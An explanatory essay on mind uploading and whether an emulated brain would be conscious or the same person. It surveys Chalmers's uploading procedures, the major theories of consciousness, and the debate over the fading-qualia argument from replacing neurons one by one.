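# Mind uploading and whether human consciousness could run on digital hardware

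## What mind uploading is and three ways it could fail

Mind uploading is the idea of copying the working organisation of a person's brain into a computer and running it there, in the hope of transferring the mind as well. The running copy is called the upload, and the biological person is called the original. Nobody has yet uploaded a human being. The technical part of the project is called whole brain emulation, which means a computer model of an entire brain detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) describes it as mimicking the brain's internal causal dynamics "at a relevant level of grain". It is an open question how fine the grain must be, and whether modelling neurons and their connections is enough or the chemistry inside them matters too.

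Suppose a company offers to preserve the brain of a patient with a few months to live, scan it once scanners are good enough, and run the result as a program with her memories, temper and way of telling a story. She wants to know whether she would survive as that program or whether it would only be a memorial to her.

Her situation is only partly invented. In 2018 the start-up Nectome proposed to connect terminally ill people, under general anaesthesia, to a heart-lung machine and pump embalming chemicals into their neck arteries while they were still alive. Under the plan, as described in MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*, scientists would one day turn the preserved brain into a simulation, and "someone a lot like you, though not exactly you" would live on in a data server. Nectome has since begun advance sales. In the discussion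 under *less dead*, a LessWrong post, the company said it could preserve anyone who is terminally ill and can get to Oregon, but that it had not yet preserved anybody. Scanning a brain and running it as a simulation are much further off. A doctoral student notes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that biologists have the full wiring diagram of a worm one millimetre long but still cannot emulate its brain activity.

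### Three procedures

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three ways of getting from a brain to a program.

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect. They load this record into a computer model, which must also accurately simulate how neurons behave over time, because the record only describes the brain's structure. Then they start the model. By that point the original brain no longer exists. According to Chalmers, many people expect this form of uploading to become feasible first. The company is offering the patient roughly this procedure, with a wait of unknown length between the preservation and the scan.

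In gradual uploading, the person has a working brain throughout. A tiny device enters the brain, attaches to a single neuron, and learns to simulate that neuron's behaviour and connections. Once the simulation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, perhaps sending the processing by radio to a computer outside the skull. It then moves to another neuron and repeats the process until all the original neurons have been replaced.

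In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) describes a surgical version, adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The patient lies awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of her brain, writes a program that models them, and corrects the program until its signals match those of the tissue. The surgeon then gives her a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of her brain. She presses and releases it until she is satisfied that she notices no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the bypassed tissue and goes a fraction of a millimetre deeper. Eventually her skull is empty and her old body dies, and in Moravec's account she opens her eyes in a new one.

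Moravec called this "transmigration". He had published an earlier version in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), which used clumps of about a hundred neurons instead of layers. The word "uploading" was in print by 1992. The reference list of Filiss's *Uploading* includes articles with the word in their titles from the 1992, 1993 and 1994 issues of the futurist magazine *Extropy*.

Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain as it was. The tiny devices could in principle record neurons without replacing them. Alternatively, a scanner might read the brain from outside, as functional MRI does today, but in enough detail to follow activity at individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. Chalmers saw no prospect of such a scanner in the near future. After this procedure, the patient is still ill, and her upload exists separately on a computer.

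### The terms of the dispute

Consciousness here means subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness to distinguish it from being awake or being able to talk about oneself. There is something it is like to be the patient, for instance when her back aches. The monitor beside her bed registers her falling pulse, but there is presumably nothing it is like to be the monitor.

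Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. If an engineer replaced every electromechanical relay in an old telephone exchange with an electronic switch that responded to inputs in the same way, and kept all the connections, the exchange would have the same functional organisation. Chalmers calls a system with the same functional organisation as another its functional isomorph. A perfect upload would be a functional isomorph of the patient's brain, in which a piece of program replaces each neuron and gives the same output for the same input. As Chalmers says, it is an assumption that such an upload can exist. If some neurons do things that no computer can calculate, no program will match them.

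Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, complaining and limping. Any state that plays this role in a creature is pain, even if the creature has no nerves.

Computational functionalism makes the more specific claim that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains the dispute with a hurricane and a calculator. A simulated hurricane doesn't get anything wet, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation. Computational functionalists think the brain is like the calculator, so simulating the right computation would produce real consciousness.

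Substrate independence is the claim that the same mind could exist in different materials, as the same chess program runs on a phone and on a laptop. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists, as one reason to believe it, that the brain seems special for how it functions, "not what it's made of". Substrate independence is a weaker claim than computational functionalism. Somebody could accept that a brain rebuilt part for part from artificial neurons would have a mind, but deny that a program describing those neurons would have one. The patient needs computational functionalism, or something close to it, to be true, because the company will run a program.

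In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience. At the dentist's, a zombie would flinch, grip the chair and ask for more anaesthetic, but feel no pain. Few people think zombies exist, but the term describes what the patient fears the company will make.

### Impossible, mistaken, undesirable

Chalmers splits the question of whether the patient will survive uploading into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be her. Even if the answer to both is yes, she can still ask whether she should want to be uploaded. A "no" to each of these three questions leads to a different verdict on uploading, and she could lose something different in each case.

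Uploading is *impossible*, in the sense used here, if no upload could be conscious. The emulation might run flawlessly and greet the patient's family by name, but it would experience nothing. People who hold this view usually think consciousness depends on properties of living systems that running a program does not supply, a position called biological naturalism. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, gives a recent argument of this kind about AI in general. Software can be rerun from any earlier state any number of times, while an organism accumulates and forgets experiences irreversibly, and Belrose takes this irreversibility to be central to life and consciousness. If uploading is impossible in this sense, the patient does not survive it.

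Uploading is *mistaken* if the upload is conscious but is not the patient. Someone wakes up with the patient's memories and her affection for her children, and may have a good life, but the patient does not live it. Moravec set out this objection in 1986 in order to reject it. According to the objection, the copy is "a self-deluded imposter", and copying that destroys the original kills a person. If the procedure is nondestructive, the patient can watch the upload on a screen, chatting to her daughter, while she herself is still in bed and dying. Whether the outcome would be different if the scan had destroyed her brain is a question about personal identity, and Chalmers was undecided about it.

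Uploading is *undesirable* if the upload would be conscious and would be her, but she still has reason to refuse. She would keep her life but lose some of what she valued in it, or control over it. In the McGovern Institute's collection, the neuroscientist Alan Jasanoff asks what would give such an existence satisfaction or purpose, and how it could escape machine equivalents of suffering and death. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theorist at the same institute, answers that she is her body as much as her thoughts, and that she values her connection to the natural world and to other people. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, raises a more mundane worry. An upload runs on an operating system that may be controlled by someone who doesn't have its interests in mind. According to the survey, this ought to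 bother the patient more if she believes the upload would be her, because mistreatment of a mere copy would happen to someone else.

If uploading is impossible or mistaken, the destructive procedure ends the patient's life, and the people around her may never find out, because the upload could still phone her family and ask about the dog as she would have. The physicist Max Tegmark suggests in his book *Life 3.0*, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Life's third act*, that uploading yourself into a machine that is an unconscious zombie would be "equivalent to committing suicide from your subjective point of view", even though your friends might not realise it.

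If the upload is conscious but is someone else, it doesn't know this either. It remembers falling asleep in the clinic and believes it has woken up.

Chalmers predicts that such doubts will fade in practice. Once people have friends and relatives with partly uploaded brains who behave as they always did, he expects that few will seriously think them unconscious. He may well be right about what people will come to believe, but the relatives' behaviour would be equally persuasive if they were zombies, a possibility that Chalmers grants logic cannot rule out.

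### Why asking the upload settles little

Suppose the daughter asks the upload whether it can feel anything. The living patient's ears would turn the question into nerve signals, one region of her brain after another would process them, and further signals would move her tongue and throat to say "of course I can". An accurate emulation has a counterpart for every step in this physical chain, and each counterpart passes on what the original would have. The upload therefore gives the same answer, and this explanation holds whether or not it feels anything.

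The same point can be put in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after some piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio:

P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

If the emulation is accurate and the patient would have said yes, the upload will almost certainly say it is conscious, whether or not it is. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so if the daughter thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance that the upload was conscious, she should still think so afterwards. A "no" would be more surprising, but the most likely explanation would be that something went wrong with the copying.

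All this applies only to accurate emulations. If experience influenced neurons in a way that no program can compute, an unconscious emulation would eventually behave differently from the original, so its behaviour would be informative.

One respondent to the *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* survey pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading will remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical reservations will probably be unhappy to learn what it is running on. Two patients could therefore undergo the same procedure and their uploads could give opposite verdicts on it, each repeating what the patient had thought beforehand.

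The button in Moravec's operating room has a similar problem. The surgeon adjusted the program so that the patient's brain would receive the same signals as before, and it is receiving those signals when she presses the button and reports no difference. Her report is good evidence that the program is accurate. The argument from gradual replacement is meant to show that it is evidence of something more.

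Chalmers points out that there is no "consciousness meter" even for humans. But we can judge other people by more than what they say, because they have the same kind of brain and body as we do. For an upload, the only evidence is what it says and its functional organisation, and whether that is enough is disputed. Lienkaemper doubts that a measurement would help much at present, because no theory of consciousness is complete enough to make one trustworthy, and a measurement that worked on human brains might not work on machines. Even if everyone accepted functionalism, an upload's claim to be conscious would not settle the question. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a version of functionalism on which two systems can match in behaviour and self-report but differ in experience because their internal structures differ.

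The upload's testimony also can't settle whether it is the same person as the original. After a nondestructive scan, the woman who was scanned and the upload would each claim to be the person who signed the consent form, and each would remember signing it.

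## What the main views of consciousness say about an upload

Suppose the company can do everything it promised. The patient's emulation runs on an ordinary server and has exactly the same functional organization as her brain. Cameras, microphones and an artificial body supply the signals that once came from her eyes, ears and skin. One might hope to tell from each view of consciousness whether this upload is conscious.

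It is hard to tell what most philosophical views of consciousness imply about an upload. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework from September 2026 for assessing AI consciousness, separates two questions that people easily confuse. The first is why any physical process comes with experience at all, which Chalmers named the hard problem. The second is which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. Physicalists, dualists, panpsychists and idealists disagree mainly about the first. A patient considering uploading needs to know whether her upload's organisation is of a kind that goes with experience, and people who share a position on the hard problem often disagree about that.

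### Physicalism does not guarantee a conscious upload

Physicalists hold that minds, like everything else in the concrete world, are physical or depend entirely on the physical. Some physicalists infer that if the mind is only the brain's activity, a good enough copy of that activity will have a mind, but others reject this inference.

Functionalists, most of whom are physicalists, generally accept that an upload could be conscious. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed an early version of functionalism in 1967, in a paper he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He described a creature by a machine table, which gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. The table doesn't specify what the states consist of. On Putnam's hypothesis, a creature can feel pain if it fits the right kind of table, and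 it is in pain when its damage sensors send inputs that it strongly prefers not to receive.

An accurate emulation satisfies the same table as the patient's brain did. On this view, when sensors in the artificial body signal damage to its back, the upload is in pain in the same sense as she was. But Putnam treated pain as a state of the whole organism and assumed a fixed physical make-up for its sense organs, so a strict reader might not accept this for an upload whose body is only simulated. Chalmers allows both the body and its surroundings to be virtual.

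The philosopher Keith Frankish reaches a similar conclusion on more radical grounds. He is an illusionist, who denies that phenomenal consciousness as philosophers describe it exists. In his view, people do perceive things and hurt, and their brains monitor these processes in a way that gives them the impression of having qualia, the private, indescribable felt qualities of experience. The upload would have the same monitoring and therefore the same impression. It would lack qualia, but the patient never had them, so uploading would not deprive her of them. Chalmers objects that having the impression of being in pain is already an experience. If he is right, the patient can still ask whether the upload has that experience or only the processing that leads to reports of it.

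Identity theorists are physicalists who can deny that an upload would be conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, the modern view began with U. T. Place and Herbert Feigl in the 1950s, and J. J. C. Smart soon joined them. They held that experiences just are brain processes, as lightning is an electric discharge. "Lightning" and "electric discharge" differ in meaning, and people had to discover that they refer to the same thing.

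In the identity theory's standard example, pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. The server has no C-fibres, only stored numbers that change as the firing of the patient's C-fibres would have changed, and on this theory those changes are not pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) points out that the theory seems to entail that creatures with brains unlike ours cannot share our sensations, however similar their internal organisation. So a patient who becomes convinced that the mind is nothing more than the brain has learned very little about whether her upload would be conscious.

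Putnam objected to the identity theory by pointing to octopuses. They get hungry, and he thought they certainly feel pain, but their brains are very different from ours. If hunger is one physical-chemical state in a mammal and another in an octopus, it is not identical with either. Philosophers call this multiple realisability and readily extend it to machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain as one type of physical state in a human and another in a robot.

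But an octopus, unlike a robot, has neurons. *From cacophony to hierarchy* cautions that evidence of different physical systems playing the same mental role is not by itself evidence that any material will do. The octopus is therefore stronger evidence against a strict identity theory than for a conscious upload. Even the case against identity theory is disputed, and Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, considers the question still open.

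One version of the identity theory favours uploading. The philosopher David Lewis argued that an experience is whatever state has that experience's typical causes and effects, and that in humans certain physical states have them. In an upload, states of the server's hardware would have those causes and effects, so by Lewis's reasoning they would be the upload's experiences.

### Rejecting physicalism does not rule one out

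René Descartes held that the mind is an immaterial substance that steers the body, a view called substance dualism. This seems to rule out uploading, because a scanner records only the brain. An emulation built from the scan would not even be a perfect emulation, because it would leave out whatever was steering the neurons. Putnam pointed out that a body and a soul together could satisfy a machine table, which makes functionalism "not incompatible with dualism", but a scan of the brain would then capture only part of the table.

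Even if the emulation behaves perfectly, a dualist still has to decide whether a mind attaches to it. If none does, the upload is not conscious. If a new mind does, the upload is conscious but is a different person with the patient's memories. The idea that the mind is immaterial does not settle which would happen. A dualist who believes that discoverable laws connect minds to bodies can at least hope to find out, but one who denies that there are such laws cannot, because no examination of the upload would reveal whether it had a mind.

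Chalmers is the clearest example of a non-physicalist who believes in uploading. He is a property dualist, meaning he thinks there is only one kind of substance but that it has experiential properties as well as physical ones. Part of his case is that there is no contradiction in a world physically identical to ours but full of zombies, which have no experiences, so the physical facts alone do not determine the facts about experience. He believes that in our world, further laws of nature link physical systems to experiences, so zombies are possible only in the sense that a universe with different laws of gravity is possible.

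Whether the upload is conscious then depends on which physical features the laws link to experience. Chalmers thinks the relevant feature is functional organisation. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* states his principle of organisational invariance, that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has experiences just like those of the original. The upload has the same organisation as the brain it copies, so on his view it is conscious. Another property dualist might think that the laws link experience to carbon chemistry and conclude that the upload feels nothing. Chalmers replies that nobody knows how silicon could give rise to experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no principled difference between them that would favour neurons.

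Panpsychists believe that the basic constituents of matter have experience in some very simple form. If so, the electrons in the server have it, but so do those in the monitor beside the patient's bed. She is hoping for a single subject who remembers her children, and panpsychists have no agreed account of how tiny experiences combine into one. They evidently combine in a brain, and if functional organisation is what combines them, they will combine in the server too. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant on which only things made of carbon have the right inner nature, so the upload would not be conscious. The philosopher Philip Goff has defended a version in which the universe as a whole is conscious and individual minds are partitions of it. On that version, whether the upload has a mind of its own depends on whether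 a running program marks out a partition.

Idealists hold that experience is what fundamentally exists and that matter is how it appears. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, build on the idealism of the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup and call mind uploading "incoherent". Kastrup compares an individual mind to a whirlpool in an ocean of experience, which has to keep itself distinct from the water around it. Bekkers and Ciaunica argue that, because boundaries decay, only a system that continually produces its own components from raw matter can stay distinct. A living cell does this, but a server arrives with its parts already made and runs on electricity supplied from outside, so its only boundary is the one we choose to draw around it.

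This argument depends almost entirely on the requirement of self-production and very little on idealism. The philosopher Evan Thompson also connects consciousness with the self-production of living things, without relying on idealism, and an idealist who dropped the requirement could accept the upload. Bekkers and Ciaunica also say that their criterion doesn't require any particular material, so a machine that built itself from raw matter might in principle satisfy it. They discuss the biologist Michael Levin, an opponent who also rejects physicalism. He thinks physical systems give access to patterns that exist independently of matter, and his view supports substrate independence.

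### Two friendly scientific theories and an unfriendly one

Scientific theories of consciousness are more specific about what a system has to do, so it is easier to apply them to the upload.

The psychologist Bernard Baars, who developed global workspace theory, compared the mind to a theatre. Specialised processes, such as those for vision, memory and language, work separately in the dark and compete for a small lit stage. Whatever reaches the stage is broadcast to the whole audience. The patient is conscious of her aching back when information about it wins the competition and becomes available to speech, memory and planning at once. An accurate emulation would reproduce the competition and the broadcast, so on this theory the upload would also be conscious of the ache.

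Higher-order theorists such as the philosopher David Rosenthal hold that a mental state is conscious if and only if the system represents itself as being in that state. The patient's brain registers the damage and also represents her as being in pain. The program copies both representations, so on this view the upload's pain is conscious too.

Both theories have critics. Some think global workspace theory explains how information becomes available for use but not why this feels like anything. Higher-order theorists have to explain how an unconscious thought can make another state conscious. These objections apply to the brain as much as to the upload. If broadcasting doesn't explain the patient's experience, something else does, and no one knows whether the scan would capture it.

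*From cacophony to hierarchy* raises another reservation, specific to computers, by distinguishing two readings of global workspace theory. In one, the broadcast is a pattern of information processing, which any computer can run. In the other, the broadcast has to exist in the physical causal structure of the hardware, and a processor that works through it one instruction at a time may not qualify. Integrated information theory is the best-known theory that puts consciousness in the hardware's causal structure.

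The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff deny that the upload would be conscious. They propose that moments of experience occur when quantum states in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, collapse through a process involving gravity. The server has no microtubules, and its chips process ordinary bits. Penrose also argues that the mind is not computable. Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, but mathematicians can see that many such systems are consistent. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do something no program can. If he is right, a perfect emulation could not exist. Critics usually reply that mathematicians may be wrong about which systems are consistent, and that nobody has shown that they could see the consistency of whatever system describes their own reasoning.

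The quantum part of the proposal faces a timing problem. Tegmark calculated that quantum superpositions in the brain would break down within 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas neural processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed the calculation in 2002, and some researchers have since reported quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, though those reports are contested. To support the theory, researchers would also have to show that quantum effects in neurons produce experience, not just that they occur.

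### "Not computation" and "not on this machine"

Someone who says that the mind isn't a program may mean that computation is not enough for consciousness, or that a digital computer cannot be conscious. Campero and colleagues designed their framework to keep these two claims apart. They sort fourteen objections in two ways. The first is by level: an objection may concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs, the algorithm that produces them, or the physical material that runs the algorithm. The second is by force:

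- A degree 1 objection is that consciousness depends on something other than computation, or on something in addition to it. Digital machines might still have that something.
- A degree 2 objection is that digital consciousness would be very hard to achieve in practice.
- A degree 3 objection is that digital consciousness is impossible.

Five of the fourteen objections are degree 1, three are degree 2 and six are degree 3. An objection's degree depends on how one reads it. For example, Campero and colleagues put the Penrose–Hameroff proposal at degree 1 if quantum computation counts as digital, and probably at degree 3 if it does not.

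Someone can reject computational functionalism and still think the server could be conscious. For example, they might believe that experience requires a program's steps to happen at roughly the speed of a brain. A program specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take, so the company could run the patient's upload at one step per century and it would still perform the same computation. This person would say that the slowed upload felt nothing, but could accept that it was conscious at normal speed. On this view, consciousness requires the right speed as well as the right computation, and today's hardware can provide that speed.

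Someone may also hold the reverse combination, that the mind is entirely computation but the computation is analog. A mercury thermometer is analog because it represents a higher temperature by a taller column, whereas a digital one stores numerals. Neurons rely on continuously varying quantities such as the exact timing of their signals, and mathematicians have found differential equations whose solutions an analog computer could compute but no digital one can. Nobody has shown that brains use this, or that consciousness would depend on it if they did. Campero and colleagues note that if consciousness does depend on it, digital consciousness is impossible, so uploading to a digital computer would fail. The company could still try uploading the patient to analog hardware.

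Campero and colleagues wrote with AI in mind, and some of the objections apply differently to an upload. Several biologists and philosophers doubt that AI will soon be conscious because it lacks the brain's dense integration of chemistry, cells and large-scale rhythms. A perfect emulation would have that integration by definition, at least as far as it is a matter of organisation, so the objection becomes a doubt about whether anyone could build one.

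### Which level of description matters

*From cacophony to hierarchy* frames the remaining disagreement as one about how much detail matters for consciousness. Any system can be described more coarsely or more finely. A gas, for example, can be described by its temperature or by the position of every molecule. The critical level for consciousness is the coarsest description that still includes everything consciousness depends on. The framework has five candidates for this level: behaviour, computation, the physical causal structure of the hardware, the self-maintaining functions of an organism, and the organism's engagement with its environment.

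A perfect emulation matches the patient in behaviour and computation. On an ordinary server it differs from her in causal structure, and it has no metabolism to maintain. How well it does on the fifth level depends on its artificial body. The framework combines such judgements in a weighted average:

credence that the system is conscious = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

Here each w is one's confidence that a given level is the critical one, and each p is the probability that the system has what that level requires. As a rough illustration, if p for the upload is 1 at the first two levels and 0 at the other three, someone who finds all five levels equally likely to be critical will get 0.4. A committed computational functionalist will get a result close to 1, and someone convinced that consciousness needs a living body will get one close to 0.

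For current language models, the framework's illustrative results range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, partly because people disagree about what the models actually do. For a perfect upload, there is no such disagreement about the first two levels, so nearly all of the spread comes from the weights given to each level. Someone who has no idea which level matters gets 0.4.

The table applies each view to the perfect emulation on an ordinary computer. A "yes" means only that uploading is "not impossible", since it could still be mistaken or undesirable.

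| View | Is the emulation conscious? | Verdict on uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Yes | Not impossible |
| Illusionism | As much as the patient was | Not impossible |
| Identity theory, strict version | No, or not with her kind of experience | Impossible, on the usual reading |
| Identity theory, Lewis's version | Yes | Not impossible |
| Substance dualism | Only if a mind attaches to the machine | Impossible, or mistaken if the mind is a new one |
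| Chalmers's property dualism | Yes, by a law of nature | Not impossible |
| Panpsychism | Depends on what combines simple experiences | Open |
| Idealism of Bekkers and Ciaunica | No | Impossible |
| Global workspace theory | Yes, if the broadcast is a computation | Not impossible |
| Higher-order theories | Yes | Not impossible |
| Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory | No | Impossible on ordinary computers |

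## The argument from replacing neurons one by one

The best-known argument that an upload would be conscious comes from Chalmers's 1995 paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. It uses an older scenario. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined swapping brain cells for chips in 1980, and Moravec's robot surgeon does something similar. Chalmers asks what the person would experience partway through the swap and finds every answer except "the same as before" hard to believe.

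### The principle of organisational invariance

The conclusion he wants is his principle of organisational invariance, that a functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences. The 1995 paper spells out what the two systems must share. To specify a functional organisation, one gives a number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which they affect one another. For each component the rule has the form

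next state of component i = fᵢ(current states of all components, inputs to the system)

and further rules give the system's outputs. The description has to be detailed enough to settle everything the system is able and disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain probably achieves this. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise the patient's sleeping twin might count as sharing her organisation.

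Chalmers proposes the principle as a law of nature linking physical systems to experience, not as a logical necessity. His argument could not show that the principle is logically necessary, because it starts from the observed fact that brains like ours are conscious, which is not a truth of logic. He also says the argument makes the principle plausible but does not prove it.

The principle also concerns only what a functional isomorph of a brain would experience if one existed, not whether anyone could build one.

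### Fading qualia

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears fans shouting and has a throbbing headache. He then supposes that Robot, his silicon isomorph, is in the same situation but experiences nothing.

1. A surgeon replaces one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that has the same inputs and outputs, using tiny converters to exchange electrical and chemical signals with its neighbours. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron, links the two chips directly, and continues until no neurons are left. The result is a copy of Robot.
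2. The functional organisation is the same at every stage, so the behaviour never changes. At every stage the subject sincerely says that the uniforms are bright.
3. Along the way, experience must stay, vanish suddenly, or fade.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly.
5. It is very unlikely to fade while the subject, thinking clearly, goes on believing that nothing has changed.
6. So it probably stays, and Robot is conscious after all.

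The case for premise 4 is that a sudden loss would make a whole field of experience depend on a single neuron. By swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth, the surgeon could make the subject's experience of the basketball game vanish and return. If the surgeon replaced smaller parts, the experience could depend on a few molecules. Any threshold would be arbitrary, and Chalmers says that no known fundamental law contains a jump of this kind.

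The philosophers Sebastián and Martínez challenged premise 4 in 2024 with an equation for the vividness of experience, H:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

L depends on the number of working neurons. As L falls from 0 to −0.25, the steady level of vividness drops only from 1 to about 0.71. Below −0.25 the only steady level is zero, so a tiny further loss of neurons extinguishes experience. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that no reason has been given to think experience obeys such an equation. Even in this model, vividness passes through every value on its way down, so experience still fades for a time.

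For premise 5, Chalmers describes Joe, a system halfway between himself and Robot. If experience fades, Joe perhaps sees pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roar, and feels a mild twinge instead of a headache. But Joe complains about the noise and the headache, and believes what he says. He isn't confused or ill, and he reasons as well as Chalmers does. When people fall asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, but Joe can still tell apart shades of red that, by hypothesis, look the same to him.

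People often retell the argument in a weaker form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction: replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so replacing all of them one by one makes no difference either. The same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, if taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers allows that many small changes could add up to a large one. He argues instead that if consciousness were lost during the replacement, the intermediate cases would be implausible.

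### Searle's patient who cannot cry out

The philosopher John Searle accepted that experience might shrink while behaviour continued. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagines a patient whose doctors hold up a red object during the replacement and ask what she sees. She wants to shout that she is going blind, but hears her own voice, out of her control, saying that she sees a red object. On this account, she understands correctly what is happening to her experience but can't tell anyone.

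Chalmers answers that no process in her head corresponds to this knowledge, to her horror or to her wish to shout. Her remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done if nothing had gone wrong, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. Her thoughts would have to be independent of her brain, which only a very strong form of dualism allows.

This seems right, and it is an awkward result for Searle, who thinks that brains cause minds. Searle also suggested that the chips might leave the patient paralysed, but then they would not have preserved her functional organisation, and the principle wouldn't apply. The remaining possibility in his reply is that her experience shrinks without her realising it, as Joe's does.

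### Reports fixed by design

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed turning the thought experiment into a real procedure, the chip test. Surgeons replace the patient's brain one small part at a time, and after each swap the patient checks whether any experience has gone missing. The surgeons stop if it has. One failure might be the engineers' fault, but persistent failures would count against that kind of chip. A patient who gets to the end without noticing a loss has reason to believe that the chips support consciousness. Schneider trusts the reports made along the way because one small swap is unlikely to remove consciousness altogether, though she wouldn't trust the word of somebody whose brain was already all silicon.

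Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that these two attitudes are inconsistent. They offer a deliberately crude model in which the brain checks on its experiences by sending a query to the relevant region and reading the answer. Suppose the surgeons replace a region that normally hosts the feeling of thirst. A well-made chip returns the usual answer, so the patient concludes that she still feels thirsty, whether or not she does. Someone who doubts the finished silicon brain's report therefore has the same grounds for doubting the patient's reports during the replacement, and the test is unnecessary for someone who accepts the finished brain's report. The test could still reveal that a chip works badly, which would be useful to know but wouldn't settle whether a well-made chip preserves the experience.

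This defeats the chip test but does less damage to Chalmers's argument, which doesn't rely on the reports in the same way. His argument needs only premise 5, that a clear-thinking subject could not be so wrong. He says of a similar experiment that there would be no point in performing it, because we already know what the subject will say. But he then adds that the subject would come out more convinced than before and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. These claims conflict, because a report that was certain in advance shouldn't convince anyone.

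Schwitzgebel disputes that premise as well. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) argues that this is just the kind of case in which introspection should fail, because the chips would supply exactly the inputs it normally relies on. Some real people are badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not, but his evidence for the latter is that Joe has the same functional organisation as a healthy person. The philosopher Ned Block objects, in a passage that Mogensen discusses, that this begs the question, because Joe's introspection is misfiring completely and one could reasonably call that a malfunction.

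A functionalist can still say that healthy people who pay attention are generally right about whether a headache is severe, and that it would be odd if silicon changed this. But all the evidence for that rule comes from people with brains made of neurons. Nobody has observed whether it holds when the material changes but the functions stay the same, so premise 5 is much less secure than Chalmers makes it sound.

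Functionalists face a version of the same problem, which *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) states in general terms. Suppose a theory says that a system is conscious because of how it works inside, and the system's internal program is replaced with a different one that gives the same outputs. If the theory now gives a different answer about whether the system is conscious, it conflicts with the system's reports, which haven't changed. If no such replacement could change the answer, the inner workings were irrelevant to the theory, and it is trivial.

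### Neither conscious nor unconscious

Mogensen accepts Chalmers's premise about introspection but resists the argument. The reply is for someone who thinks that experience is identical to a kind of brain activity, as water is to H₂O.

Suppose admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without altering its shape. At some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze statue on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of somebody else. Mogensen suggests that the same holds for the neurons. The vivid experience of the game is one overall pattern of brain activity, and the chips preserve that pattern rather than turning it into the pattern for a duller experience. It only becomes less and less clear that the pattern counts as *brain* activity. So Joe does not see pale pink. It is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience,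 but he definitely has no other.

Some theories of vagueness make this more precise by allowing degrees of truth. Suppose that reasonable definitions of a brain differ in the minimum share of neural tissue they require, with the minimums spread evenly from 30% to 70%. A system that is 60% neural meets three quarters of the definitions, so it is true to degree 0.75 that the system has the vivid experience. At 40% the degree is 0.25. No single swap takes the claim from true to false, so experience doesn't vanish suddenly. It doesn't fade in Chalmers's sense either, because nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about how vivid the colours are.

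Other philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries, which we can't discover. If so, one particular swap would end Joe's experience. Mogensen argues that this is less bizarre than it sounds, and compares it to repeatedly writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks in ever fainter pencil. The writing fades, but the last legible sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow. Similarly, whatever carries the experience could decay while the colours in it stayed vivid until it ended.

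The reply runs into difficulty if the surgeons start with all the neurons that handle vision. Joe should then lose his sight, keep his hearing, and wrongly insist that he can see, the sort of error Chalmers finds incredible. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of a single brain-wide pattern, so that Joe cannot lose his sight while keeping his hearing. This assumption is a form of holism, and in an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) called the need for it the reply's greatest weakness.

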